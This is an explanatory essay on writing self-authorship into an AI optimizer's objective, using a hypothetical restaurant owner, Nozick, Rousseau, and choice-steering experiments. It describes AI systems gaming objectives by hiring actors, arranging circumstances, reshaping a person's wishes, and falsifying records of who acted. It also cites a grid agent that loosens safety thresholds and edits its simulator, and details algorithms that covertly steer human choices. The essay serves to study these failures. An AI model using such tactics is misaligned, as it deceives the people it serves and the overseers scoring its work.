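# Writing self-authorship into an AI's objective: can "they achieved it themselves" be optimized without rigging?

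## What does it mean to put self-authorship into an objective?

A success is self-authored when the person who enjoys it brought it about through their own choices and work. Most people care about this. Few would say that a degree bought by a rich uncle is as good to have as one the student earned, even if the two look identical. Philosophers discuss the difference under headings such as achievement, autonomy and manipulation. It is a more practical problem in AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, because designers build AI systems to pursue goals, and a goal that covers only what people end up with leaves out whether they got it themselves.

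Suppose Ana is opening a restaurant. She wants it to still be open in three years, and she wants that to happen through her own efforts. A highly capable AI system is assigned to help her. What objective should its designers give it?

### Optimizers, policies and objectives

An optimizer is an agent that picks, from its available policies, the one that scores highest on its objective. A policy is a full plan of conduct, fixing what the agent does in every situation it might meet. The objective is the function by which the optimizer scores what happens. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, build this from two ingredients. The environment, ρ(o | π), gives the probability of each outcome o if the agent follows policy π. The reward function, r(o), attaches a number to each outcome. The optimizer then takes the policy with the highest expected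 reward:

π* = argmax over π of Σ ρ(o | π) · r(o), summing over all outcomes o

For Ana, let r be 1 if the restaurant is open after three years and 0 if it is not. Suppose teaching her bookkeeping gives a 50% chance that it stays open, and secretly paying her rent gives a 95% chance. The optimizer pays the rent because 95% is higher than 50%, not out of malice or misunderstanding. Existing AI systems only approximate such an optimizer, and Marklund and colleagues treat the maximizing policy as the way a very capable agent would behave.

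That reward function scores an end state: how things stand when the three years are up. A history is the whole sequence of states and actions that leads to the end state, including who did what. With s for states and a for actions, a history of T steps is

h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

where each a lists what the AI did at that step and also what Ana and everyone else did. Many histories finish in the same state. In one, Ana haggles over the lease, loses two head chefs and learns to price a menu. In another the AI does all of this while she sleeps. An objective on end states has to give the two the same score, and an objective on histories does not.

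The word "outcome" tends to hide this choice. Marklund and colleagues call a reward function consequentialist when the desirability of an outcome is "independent of how it was generated". Such a function can still score self-authorship if the outcome includes the history of how a result came about. In their main example, a coding agent that maintains a company's software, the outcome is a trajectory of prompts, data and test logs.

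### Nozick's machines

The best-known reason to doubt that anyone could give Ana what she wants comes from a thought experiment. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that stimulates people's brains so that they think and feel they are writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) describes the passage as perhaps the most widely discussed in his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in for life, and the first reason he gave was that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

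He then imagined more machines, each meant to supply what the last one lacked. A transformation machine turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. A result machine produces in the world any result that they would have produced.

For Ana, the result machine is the troubling one. An objective that requires a real restaurant with real diners already excludes the experience machine, which would leave her in a tank believing that she owned a restaurant. The result machine would give her a real restaurant, even the same one she would have built, down to the menu, but she would not have built it herself. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about these machines. He wrote that perhaps people desire to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality, and that no machine can do this for them. In 1989 he added that part of what people want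 to be real is their "actually (and freely) choosing".

Some goods seem impossible to give to people, because giving them destroys them. If so, a powerful optimizer can give people almost anything except the successes they would have been proudest of, and each success it hands over leaves them one fewer to earn.

Ana wants to open her restaurant herself, and that is enough to make a ready-made one the wrong thing to give her. This conclusion doesn't depend on Nozick's thought experiment, which leaves room for objections. Nozick chose not to pursue the details of the result machine, and a reader who believes that only felt experience matters can still choose to plug in. He also held that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, which is disputable.

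### Aiming at the doing

A machine that lives Ana's life for her fails her, but an optimizer doesn't have to be such a machine. The delivered restaurant falls short because Ana didn't make it succeed. That is a fact about its history, and an objective can depend on history, so "Ana achieved X herself" is as legitimate a target as X. Designers can therefore add an authorship condition, which requires that the success come about through the person's own agency. Under the new objective, a restaurant that the AI ran on Ana's behalf scores zero, just like one that closed. The optimizer now has as much reason to leave the business to Ana as it previously had to take it over.

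The reply is more persuasive because "deliver" can mean either doing something for people or making them more likely to do it themselves. A swimming instructor cannot swim a length for a pupil but can make the pupil far more likely to swim one, and nobody thinks that length is fake just because the instructor hoped for it. Nozick's remark about what machines cannot do concerns one agent acting in another's place. It leaves open whether a machine could make people more likely to act for themselves. Writers on AI safety have long wanted something like this. Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, hoped for a superintelligence that would leave people steering their own lives, though he ruled out programming that hope in directly.

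Economics has a precedent for scoring the process along with the result. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, distinguished culmination outcomes, meaning what is there at the end, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include the process of choice and the identity of the chooser. His example is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair, but who will not rush over and grab it. Sitting in a worse chair seems inconsistent if only the chairs are ranked, but it makes sense once the ranking includes who chose. The guest most prefers the best chair chosen by the host, then a worse chair they choose themselves, and last the best chair they choose themselves. Sen concluded that the theory of maximizing behaviour can accommodate such preferences if properly formulated, although some regularities that standard models assume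 about choice then need significant modification.

Ana's preference is the reverse of that guest's. She wants the good thing only if she took it herself. (A full objective would also have to settle whether she would rank an honest failure above a delivered success.) Sen's argument shows that a preference about who acts need not be an error or lie outside the theory of maximizing. But Sen's guest is both the person whose choosing matters and the person doing the maximizing. In Ana's case, another agent does the maximizing, and her choosing is part of what that agent is trying to bring about.

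### Writing the condition down

A sceptic may still suspect that "she did it herself" is too elusive for a mathematical objective. For finite histories the answer is short. Let C be the set of histories that satisfy the authorship condition, whatever it says, and define

U(h) = 1 if h is in C, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The expected value of U under a policy is then the probability that the policy leads to a history in C, so maximizing U means making the condition as likely as possible to hold. This construction works for any set of histories C. If authorship comes in degrees, U can take values between 0 and 1.

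Many AI methods, however, do not work with functions of whole histories. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, the standard reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. One of their examples is a robot on a grid whose state records only its position, and whose task is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal moves in every square the robot can reach, so a zigzag is optimal too. Authorship raises the same problem because whether an open restaurant in year three deserves credit depends on who did what in years one and two. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of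 goals*, compare a range of formal goal languages, most of which can express more than Markov reward can.

The usual remedy is to add the relevant history to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. Adding the outstanding request to the state makes the reward Markov again.

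*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact version. In its smallest example, an agent can move back and forth between two states and is rewarded only the first time it reaches the second. No reward function defined on those two states alone can express this. Adding one bit to record whether the agent has reached the second state before turns the two states into four, only one of which carries the reward. The general result, which goes back to earlier work by Bacchus and others, covers any expanded process that has the same start, actions and probabilities as the original and gives each expanded state the reward that the sequence leading to it would have received. Every policy for the expanded process then corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original with exactly the same value.

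In Ana's case, the expanded state at time t is the history so far, x_t = (s₀, a₀, …, s_t). Each step appends the latest actions and the next state, with the original probabilities. The reward is 0 until the three years are up, and then it is U(x_T). The total reward therefore equals U(h), so any condition on finite histories can be written as a reward on states that record the past.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) warns that naively recording a history of length H can require up to on the order of (|S| + |A|)^H states, where |S| and |A| are the original numbers of states and actions. With ten states, four actions and one entry a day for three years, that is 14 to the power 1,095, a number with 1,256 digits. But a condition rarely needs the whole past. The method in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL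 on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) gives each condition a small automaton, a device that reads the history step by step and moves among a few internal states, and gives the reward when the automaton reaches an accepting one. A crude authorship condition for Ana needs two internal states, which only doubles the original number of states. The automaton starts in "clean" and switches permanently to "spoiled" if anyone but Ana signs a contract, hires a cook or sets a price. The objective gives a reward of 1 if the restaurant is open after three years and the automaton is still in "clean".

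### Conditions about what could have happened

The construction has two limits. First, U can use only what the history records. If the states show a signed lease but the actions don't show who negotiated it, no function of the history can distinguish a lease Ana negotiated from one the AI negotiated.

The second comes from the way people talk about credit. They say the place would have closed without Ana's work, or that she could have walked away at any time and chose to stay. These are claims about what would or could have happened, which the history doesn't record. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such tasks modal. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point, which an agent can obey without ever going back. They proved that for any one environment with known dynamics, some ordinary reward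 ranks all policies as the modal task does, but that, trivial cases aside, no single ordinary reward does so in every environment.

An objective can therefore include an authorship condition with a "could have" in it, but only relative to a model of the world. If a designer works out by hand which situations leave Ana free to quit and writes the numbers into a table, the table will be wrong in a different environment. Skalse and Abate think that kind of hand-built reward defeats the point of reinforcement learning, which is to specify tasks for environments that are still unknown. This is less of an obstacle for the optimizer in Ana's case, because it already needs a model of the world to choose a policy, and its designers can let U depend on that model as well as on the history.

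### What the condition says, and what maximizing it selects

Deciding which histories belong in C is harder than expressing the condition, as the two-state automaton shows. It stays in "clean" if the AI dictates every decision to Ana and she signs where it tells her to, but switches to "spoiled" if she sensibly lets her head chef hire a junior cook. A better condition would handle both cases but would still have to deal with others.

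When people picture Ana succeeding by herself, they picture a typical member of C, with hard work, some luck, and a bad winter. An optimizer instead chooses whichever policy makes C most probable, and that policy may work by rigging the circumstances around her.

A theorem by Marklund and colleagues suggests how much a designer might have to specify. It gives a lower bound on how many bits of information about the designer's real preferences the written objective must contain for a very capable optimizer to do acceptably well. The bound is the product of two factors. One grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a single acceptable outcome. The other is roughly the number of acceptable outcomes needed as fallbacks, since any particular one will probably be out of reach. For their coding agent, they imagine terabytes multiplied by millions or billions. In one example, such an agent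 runs the software of an electricity grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator. A designer can patch either trick after noticing it, but the list of possible tricks is too long to write out in advance.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that knowing the true value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of the others. Human judgments about who deserves credit surely have more pattern than that, so the bound does not show that Ana's objective is hopeless. Scoring histories instead of end states still does not avoid the bound, because the outcomes in the theorem can already be whole trajectories. An authorship condition requires the designer to value Ana's conduct correctly, as well as her restaurant.

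## How could circumstances be rigged to meet the condition?

The optimizer in Ana's case could choose from five policies. It could leave her alone, coach her by teaching her bookkeeping and going through the lease with her, or run the restaurant itself. It could leave every decision to her and pay actors to eat there. Or it could forecast the decisions she would make on each street and in each year she might open, then arrange for her to open where and when those decisions would succeed.

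The forecast policy can leave the decision about where to open with Ana. Suppose she might open in any of a hundred combinations of street and year, all equally likely, and her own choices about menu, staff and prices would keep the place going in twenty of them. Her chance of success is then 0.20 if nobody interferes. The AI works through all hundred, finds the twenty, and arranges for her to hear of a vacant shop in one of them in the same week that the bank approves her loan. She looks round, likes it and signs. Her chance is now 0.95 rather than 1 because some forecasts are wrong.

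The figures below are illustrative. Each is the probability that a policy leads to a history that satisfies the objective in the column heading. Bold marks the policy the optimizer would pick.

| Policy | Open after three years | Open, and every business decision was hers | The same, and the customers are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Ana alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Coach her | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
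| Run the restaurant for her | **0.99** | 0 | 0 |
| Pay actors to be customers | 0.97 | **0.97** | 0 |
| Forecast her decisions and pick the street and year | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.95** |

Under the plain objective, the optimizer selects the policy in which the AI runs the restaurant. If every business decision must be Ana's, that policy scores zero, and the optimizer selects hiring the actors. If the customers must also be genuine, hiring the actors scores zero too, and the optimizer selects the forecast policy. Coaching, which is probably what the designers had in mind, scores 0.45 in every case, well below the selected policy.

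### Why each patch leads to another rigged policy

Adding a clause to the condition can't raise any policy's score, because every history that satisfies the longer condition also satisfies the shorter one. The optimizer will therefore choose coaching only once the designers have written clauses that push every higher-scoring policy below 0.45. If they overlook one and the optimizer finds it, it will choose that policy instead.

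Coaching scores 0.45 because Ana, well taught and free to choose, still fails more often than not. Any policy that lowers her risk of failure and still meets the condition as worded scores higher. Banning actors removes one way to lower that risk, but the optimizer still gains just as much from lowering it another way. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* similarly argues that the behaviour designers ban probably scored highly, so the AI will often pick the closest permitted substitute, which may be just as dangerous.

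Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, describes an imaginary system that maximizes human happiness and is repeatedly patched by its programmers. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, the programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize all prohibited drugs, and it sets out to invent a new one. They penalize forcible drugging by the AI, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, and finally to run an advertising campaign that gets people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, the problem seems to be solved. Then the system becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

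In that story the problem returns whenever the system gains new options, and the same could happen to Ana's designers. Suppose their AI cannot yet forecast her decisions, so the last row of the table is missing. The best remaining policy under the twice-patched objective is coaching. The designers watch the AI coach her and conclude that they have got the condition right. Later the AI learns to forecast her decisions, and coaching is no longer the best policy under the same objective.

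Patching works in some domains. Arbital gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a designer who dislikes the centre square can ban it and check that none of the other eight is strategically equivalent. The table is similarly small, with only five policies, so a third patch, against forecasting, would close the last loophole. In a real city, there are far too many policies to check. After the ban on actors, the AI could give the neighbours vouchers, buy the rival café on the corner and shut it, or persuade a firm of four hundred accountants to move in across the road.

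Arbital suggests listing what the AI may do, in conservative categories, instead of what it may not. Ana's AI might be allowed to teach bookkeeping and explain contracts, and nothing else. That would remove the bottom three rows and leave coaching on top, but it would also rule out much harmless help that nobody thought to list. Coaching is also a broad category, so an AI that knows how Ana reacts can still steer her to the right street by choosing which true lesson to teach her and when.

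### Staged success and arranged success

The actors give Ana staged success, which is partly fake. Her dining room is full, but nobody came for the food. With the forecast, she has arranged success. Hungry people pay for dishes she put on the menu, cooked by staff she hired. Her choices and their results are real, but the AI picked the circumstances because those choices would succeed in them.

An audit of Ana's restaurant would distinguish the staged case from the arranged one. If she found out who every customer was and why they came, she would discover in the staged case that the restaurant was never popular. In the arranged case, she would find nothing wrong. To find the AI's part, she would have to look outside the restaurant, at why she heard of that shop in that particular week. A reality clause, which requires the parts of a success to be what they seem, covers only what the audit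 covers, so it excludes the actors but not the forecast.

In Peter Weir's film *The Truman Show* (1998), a television studio adopts Truman Burbank at birth and raises him in a town inside an enormous soundstage, where his wife, best friend and boss are all actors and hidden cameras broadcast everything he does. Truman still makes decisions. The producers intend him to fall in love with Meryl, but he falls for an extra called Sylvia, so they remove Sylvia from the set. He then marries Meryl. This marriage would fully satisfy an objective that required only that Truman marry by his own choice, but it would fail a reality clause because Meryl is an actress playing a wife.

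Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile* (1762), a treatise on education built around an imaginary pupil, contains an older and better example of arranged success. In one story, a lazy boy dislikes running. Without giving him any orders, his tutor has other boys race for a cake during their walks while the pupil watches, until the pupil starts practising in secret and demands a turn. The tutor then marks out a very short course and keeps the best runner away, and the boy wins. Later the tutor gives the runners courses of different lengths and lets his pupil choose among them. The boy always takes the smoothest path, so the tutor can predict his choice and decide, more or less at will, whether he gets the cake.

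The cake, the race and the boy's effort are all real, but the tutor controls who else runs and how far. This is the forecast policy on a small scale, and it would satisfy a reality clause.

The story also suggests that an arranged success can be the first step towards real ability. The boy becomes a good runner who almost always beats the others, however long the course. When the tutor gets him to notice the unequal distances, he learns to judge them by eye nearly as well as a surveyor measures them. The tutor was aiming at that ability, but Ana's objective in the table gives no credit for it. It scores a restaurant that she could never open again without the AI the same as one that taught her the trade.

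Rousseau tells the story to recommend the method and hints that it did not happen to him, so it is poor evidence that a tutor could control a child so well. Experiments on steering people's choices are better evidence.

Someone can even arrange a person's success by opposing it. Truman's one undoubted success is his escape, in which he overcomes a lifelong fear of water and sails through a storm that the show's creator, Christof, raises to capsize him. The escape seems to be Truman's own achievement partly because Christof tried so hard to prevent it. Yet a director who wanted Truman to make a heroic escape would have needed the same fear, boat and storm. Every state and every visible action could be the same whether the director wanted to stop Truman or wanted him to escape.

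### When the optimizer can make the genuine article

Staged success is harder to distinguish from arranged success when the optimizer can produce real things on demand. In the mild case of the vouchers, real neighbours eat real dinners, but the AI pays. Whether they count as genuine customers depends on details that the word "genuine" leaves open, such as whether they would have come at full price.

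Iceman's fan fiction *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) takes this much further. A games studio builds an AI called CelestAI to run a *My Little Pony* game and gives it a single drive, to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. According to TV Tropes' reader-written guide to the story, CelestAI invents a way to upload human minds and moves people permanently into private worlds called shards. It designs each shard's inhabitants to benefit the human who lives there. One player, David, defends a pony called Butterscotch from bullies, and the two begin a romance. After he moves in for good, CelestAI gives Butterscotch her own neural network, and from then on she counts as real.

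A clause requiring David's companions to be genuine would not stop this, because CelestAI meets it by making a genuine companion who suits him. The clause about Ana's customers assumes that the AI has to find people who like her cooking, so it constrains an optimizer much less if the optimizer can make such people or change the tastes of existing ones.

CelestAI modifies new arrivals' minds during the upload so that they can move their pony bodies at once, but David has to learn magic from scratch. TV Tropes attributes this to his own values, saying he almost certainly wanted to start from nothing. CelestAI could have given him the skill, but it gave him a difficulty to overcome instead. An optimizer with an authorship condition would have strong reason to do the same, and to choose difficulties that the person is sure to overcome.

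### Easier goals, altered wishes and false records

Staging and arranging leave Ana's goal unchanged, but an optimizer can also replace it with an easier one. The objective includes a definition of "restaurant", perhaps licensed premises that serve paying customers at least once a week. A counter with four stools that opens on Saturdays would qualify, and it is much easier to keep going for three years. The AI can steer Ana to the counter without persuading her, by letting the larger premises fall through until only the counter is left. Careful drafting helps more here than elsewhere because designers can make the definition as demanding as they like, but they have to foresee which parts of the dream matter to her.

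To avoid that, they might write the condition in terms of Ana's own aims, as "she achieves whatever she sets out to achieve". The optimizer can then meet the condition more often by shaping what she wants. If a series of discouraging conversations leaves her content with a Saturday counter, she will almost always get what she set out for. Shaping her wishes also works when the goal is fixed. If Ana has absorbed the AI's taste in everything, she will make, by herself, each decision the AI would have made for her. "Every business decision was hers" is then true, even though the AI in effect runs the restaurant.

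Rousseau openly recommended this. The pupil does as he likes all day, and the tutor makes sure that he likes only what the tutor has chosen. To make Emile want to read, his family and friends send him short written invitations to treats, and he can't always find someone to read them to him in time. After missing some of the treats, he starts trying to read the notes himself. In *The Truman Show*, the producers use the same technique to keep a man at home. They stage his father's drowning to make him afraid of the sea, and the cast keep reminding him how dangerous travel is.

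CelestAI must get a person's consent before altering their mind. A businessman called Lars spends a miserable first month as a pony, then learns that CelestAI could have changed him to enjoy it. He asks why it didn't arrange for him to want the change, and then realizes that it has. CelestAI followed the rule but treated his consent as another outcome to bring about.

The last way to rig the condition is to falsify the record of who did what, since the objective can be scored only from the emails, contracts and logs. In the table, running the restaurant for Ana scores zero because the record shows that the AI made the decisions. If the AI can negotiate from her email account and log the result under her name, that policy's score returns to 0.99, the highest of any policy. Staging deceives Ana about her restaurant, whereas a false record deceives whoever or whatever computes the score, and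 Ana may know that she did nothing.

People's memories are records too. Butterscotch keeps most of her history when she becomes real, but CelestAI changes parts of it, including the constant bullying. David did stand up for her, but her past no longer includes the bullying he rescued her from.

### Wouldn't the AI know what they meant?

On one view, only a stupid machine would make the mistake of rigging. An AI that can forecast three years of Ana's decisions can surely work out that she would hate the actors. It should also know that the designers wrote "the customers are genuine" to try to rule out a whole class of tricks, and that they would have banned the others if they had thought of them.

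The premise is reasonable, and today's systems are evidence for it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that developers begin by training models on vast amounts of human writing, which plausibly gives the models human-like concepts of helpfulness and honesty very early. It also grants that a system can know what such a concept means without being motivated by it.

The optimizer weights the score U(h) of each history by its probability ρ(h | π). What Ana and the designers meant is a fact about people, so it belongs in ρ, the optimizer's predictions of what will happen. The score U is still whatever the designers wrote. Knowing what Ana meant helps the optimizer predict that she will close the restaurant in disgust if she finds out about the actors, so an AI that understands her feelings better will hide the actors more carefully.

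Designers could try to write the meaning into U by having the AI maximize the condition they intended. This improves on a list of bans because it covers tricks that nobody listed. But "what we intended" also needs a definition. It could be what the designers would say if the AI asked them, in which case the AI gains by asking persuasively. It could be what they would say after long reflection, but then someone has to specify what counts as reflection and who may influence it. The AI will maximize whichever definition they choose, and they have to choose it and build it in correctly before they have an AI capable enough to help them.

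Even a perfect reading of the designers' intentions might not settle Ana's case. Nearly everyone would agree that the actors violate the spirit of the condition, but the forecast is harder to judge. Some people who learned that an AI had steered the right shop their way would call it a lucky break, while others would feel that the AI had taken the achievement from them. If the designers never decided which view they held, the AI has no intended meaning to find.

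A different objection is that nobody will build such an optimizer. One commenter on Arbital's entry doubts that anyone will try to maximize something and patch out the bad solutions, because the commenter considers that idea "totally doomed". The commenter argues that designers who want something they can't define explicitly will have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. The reply in the thread is that the real disagreement may be over whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich space of options. Iceman has since moved towards the commenter's side, arguing that language models work nothing like CelestAI because they learn human values from text.

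This limits what we can conclude from the table. A system that has learned from people how a decent coach behaves might coach Ana without ever searching for the policy with the highest score. Whether it keeps doing so depends on how its makers use it and train it afterwards. If they ask it for the plan most likely to keep her restaurant open, or keep the versions credited with the most surviving restaurants, they bring back the pressure towards the rigged policies.

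## How far can people be steered while choosing for themselves?

The forecast policy requires the AI to get Ana to take a particular shop in a particular week while leaving the decision to her. Several research teams have tried to steer real people's choices in a similar way, under rules that stopped the teams from improving the option they wanted people to choose.

### A competition to bias choices

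*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the Choice Engineering Competition, in which designers try to make strangers prefer one of two equally good options. A participant chooses between the options on a screen 100 times in a row. After each choice, the participant learns whether it earned a one-cent reward, but not what the other option would have paid. The designer decides on which trials each option carries a reward, and tries to get participants to choose a secret target option as often as possible.

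The rules require each option to carry a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 trials, so the rewards can't all go on the target. Both options offer the same total reward, and someone who clicks at random can expect to collect 25 cents.

The organizers recruited 3,521 people online and tested one contestant's entry on each of them. The winning algorithm was RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), which its designers describe in Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than twice as often as the alternative.

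RaCaS is based on a hunch that people like following a pattern and dislike losing it. It starts with an easy pattern, rewarding every second click on the target for the first 11 trials. It then rewards every third click from trial 12, every fourth from trial 26, and every fifth from trial 41, so a participant who has worked out one pattern soon has another to work out. Rewards then become more frequent, coming every fourth click from trial 61 and every third for the last 20 trials.

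The pattern stops if a participant tries the other option, and it starts again only when they have settled back on the target. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, RaCaS switches to an easier pattern to draw them back.

RaCaS must also place 25 rewards on the other option, and it puts many of them where the participant won't find them. Suppose someone has clicked the target on trials 30, 31 and 32 without a reward, and the fourth click is due to pay. RaCaS puts a reward on both options for trial 33. The participant clicks the target, collects the expected cent, and never learns that the other option would have paid too. RaCaS puts any remaining rewards for the other option in the last few trials.

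People sensibly concluded from what they saw that the target was the better option. About three-quarters of the rewards they collected came from it, and on average they found fewer rewards per click on the other option. They could not count the rewards they had missed. The less they tried the other option, the more chances RaCaS had to place that option's rewards where people were unlikely to find them.

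The more lopsided a participant's choices were, in either direction, the less that participant tended to earn. Those who split their choices fairly evenly, with 40% to 60% on the target, collected 28 rewards on average, against 24.6 for the rest. This is only a correlation, but a likely explanation is that people who kept exploring found the rewards left for the end.

### Hunches and models

RaCaS came from an intuition and beat every other entry, but the organizers seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from their contest. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that the most successful way to shape behaviour in their task was "choice engineering", the use of quantitative models of how people choose. Hebrew University's press release *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule was based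 on CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies such as inertia and following trends, and that it significantly outperformed schedules based on intuition alone.

The likely explanation is that the competition had two tracks, which the organizers judged separately. In the static track, contestants fixed all the rewards in advance and every participant got the same schedule. In the dynamic track, a program could place the next trial's rewards after seeing the participant's choices so far. RaCaS was a dynamic entry, and the praise for CATIE makes sense only if it refers to the static track.

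If so, the two results don't settle whether using a model works better than intuition, because RaCaS could also react. Dan and Loewenstein had estimated that advantage by simulating a participant who followed Q-learning, a standard mathematical model of learning from rewards. A common-sense schedule, with the target's rewards first and the other option's last, drew 55% of the participant's choices to the target. The best static schedule they computed from the model drew 64%, and a dynamic one drew 70%. The simulations also showed that model-based steering can fail when the model is wrong, since schedules computed for a CATIE participant drew only 53% and 52% of the Q-learner's choices to the target.

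An AI helping Ana could therefore steer her by planning the whole sequence in advance, if it had an accurate model of her. It could also steer her a long way with only a rough generalization about people, as long as it could watch what she did and adjust.

### An adversary that found its own tactics

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues wrote RaCaS's rules by hand. Five years earlier, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, reached almost the same figure with a program that learned its own tactics. They used the same task, with 100 choices and exactly 25 rewards on each option.

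The researchers first trained a neural network to predict a person's next choice, using the choices of 484 people who had done the task in earlier experiments. They then used this network as a simulated person to train a second program, the adversary, which placed the rewards and received a point each time the simulated person chose the target. Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 real people. During each session, the first network processed the person's choices and supplied the adversary with a running summary of what that person had learned. The participants chose the target 70% of the time.

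Simulations of the adversary's play show that it learned to hide rewards without being programmed to. It opened with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, it used up the other option's rewards on trials when that option was unlikely to be chosen. If the person switched to the other option, it briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated person tended to try the other option once and then go straight back to the target, so the adversary placed a reward on the other option just after each visit.

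This steering required knowing how people in particular choose. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary against a Q-learning algorithm and then tested it on their simulated person, it succeeded only 58% of the time.

They also gave the technique a benevolent goal. In a ten-round game, an investor receives 20 units each round and sends some of them to a trustee. The experimenters triple whatever the investor sends, and the trustee returns as much as they like. Real people played the investor and an adversary played the trustee. One adversary, trained to earn as much as it could, repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last. Another, trained to make the two players' totals equal, also began with generous repayments to build trust, and it narrowed the gap between the totals.

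Ana's AI would resemble the fair-minded trustee. That trustee treats investors much better than the greedy one does, but it still chooses each repayment partly to influence what the investor does next.

### Fair to the letter

In both versions of the two-option task, participants made every choice themselves. The fairness rule required both options to carry the same number of rewards. The designers followed it exactly and steered participants entirely through the timing of the rewards. Dan and Loewenstein count about 6 × 10⁴⁶ static schedules that satisfy the rule, so a designer who may choose any of them has plenty of room to favour one side.

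An AI could also satisfy "every business decision was hers" while influencing what Ana hears about first or which of her experiments go well.

A stricter rule requiring rewards to be placed at random would have worked in the competition, because contestants controlled only the timing of the rewards. Forbidding programs that react to the participant would not have been enough, because the best static schedule came within about five percentage points of RaCaS. It is hard to see how to remove control over timing from an AI that is supposed to help Ana, since almost any help affects what she learns and when.

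### From cents to shops

Someone playing for a cent a click has little reason to ask whether the buttons are trustworthy. But Ana would be risking her savings, and she could ask her sister, her bank or the previous tenant about the shop.

Attempts to steer people outside the laboratory have had much smaller effects than RaCaS. Governments have spent years trying to "nudge" people, which means influencing their choices by changing how options are presented. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues that corrected for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones. After that correction, the average nudge had an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS.

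The difference isn't surprising. A typical nudge, such as a letter or the layout of a form, is the same for everyone and competes with everything else in a person's day. RaCaS responded to each of one person's hundred choices and controlled all the evidence that person had about which option was better. An AI that Ana consulted every morning would fall somewhere in between, and it would be closer to RaCaS the more of her information came through it.

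Even the winning algorithm failed to steer three choices in ten, and some participants hardly leaned towards the target. How reassuring this is depends on how many times the steering has to succeed. Suppose Ana goes along with the AI 70% of the time, independently on each occasion. If her success required her to go along with it five times in a row, that would happen only 17% of the time. But if she only has to say yes to one good shop, and the AI can offer her three in turn, the chance of a yes is 97%. An optimizer with twenty suitable combinations of street and year to offer her needs only modest influence over each answer.

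### Does feeling like the author show authorship?

Perhaps the designers could ask Ana whether she feels the restaurant's success was her own doing. If she does, that might be evidence that it was, and they could even write her answer into the objective.

The best-known experiment on such feelings is Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley's 1999 "I Spy" study, which Shepherd (2015) reviews in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*. A student and a second person, secretly an accomplice of the experimenters, rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor around a picture of toys and other small objects. Every half-minute or so they stopped the cursor, and the student rated the stop on a scale from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). Meanwhile the student heard words through headphones. On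 a few trials the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan, and the experimenters varied when the student heard its name.

Students rated how much they had intended each stop. When the accomplice forced the stop, the average rating was 44 if the word came 30 seconds before and 60 if it came 5 seconds before. When the accomplice left the stopping to the students, the average was 56. A well-timed word could therefore make a forced stop feel as intended as one the students made themselves.

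Wegner also argued that the experience of acting is systematically an illusion, but Shepherd thinks very little now supports that conclusion. Visual illusions are easy to produce too, yet vision is generally accurate. The experiment also has weaknesses. The students' hands were on the board as well, so a forced stop was partly a joint action, and a student who claimed some of the credit was not badly wrong. Free stops scored only 56, which suggests that the scale was poor at identifying a student's own actions. Each average for the forced stops came from only 27 to 40 usable ratings.

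Magicians get larger effects. In a technique called forcing, the magician controls which card a spectator picks while the spectator believes the choice is free. In Olson et al. (2015), a magician flipped through a deck and asked people to choose a card. The magician influenced the choice 98% of the time, and only 9% of participants noticed.

In *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues, 2013), a magician asked spectators at live performances how freely they had chosen a card. Those who took the card the magician was steering them toward rated their freedom about the same as those who took a different one, even when the magician had practically handed them the card.

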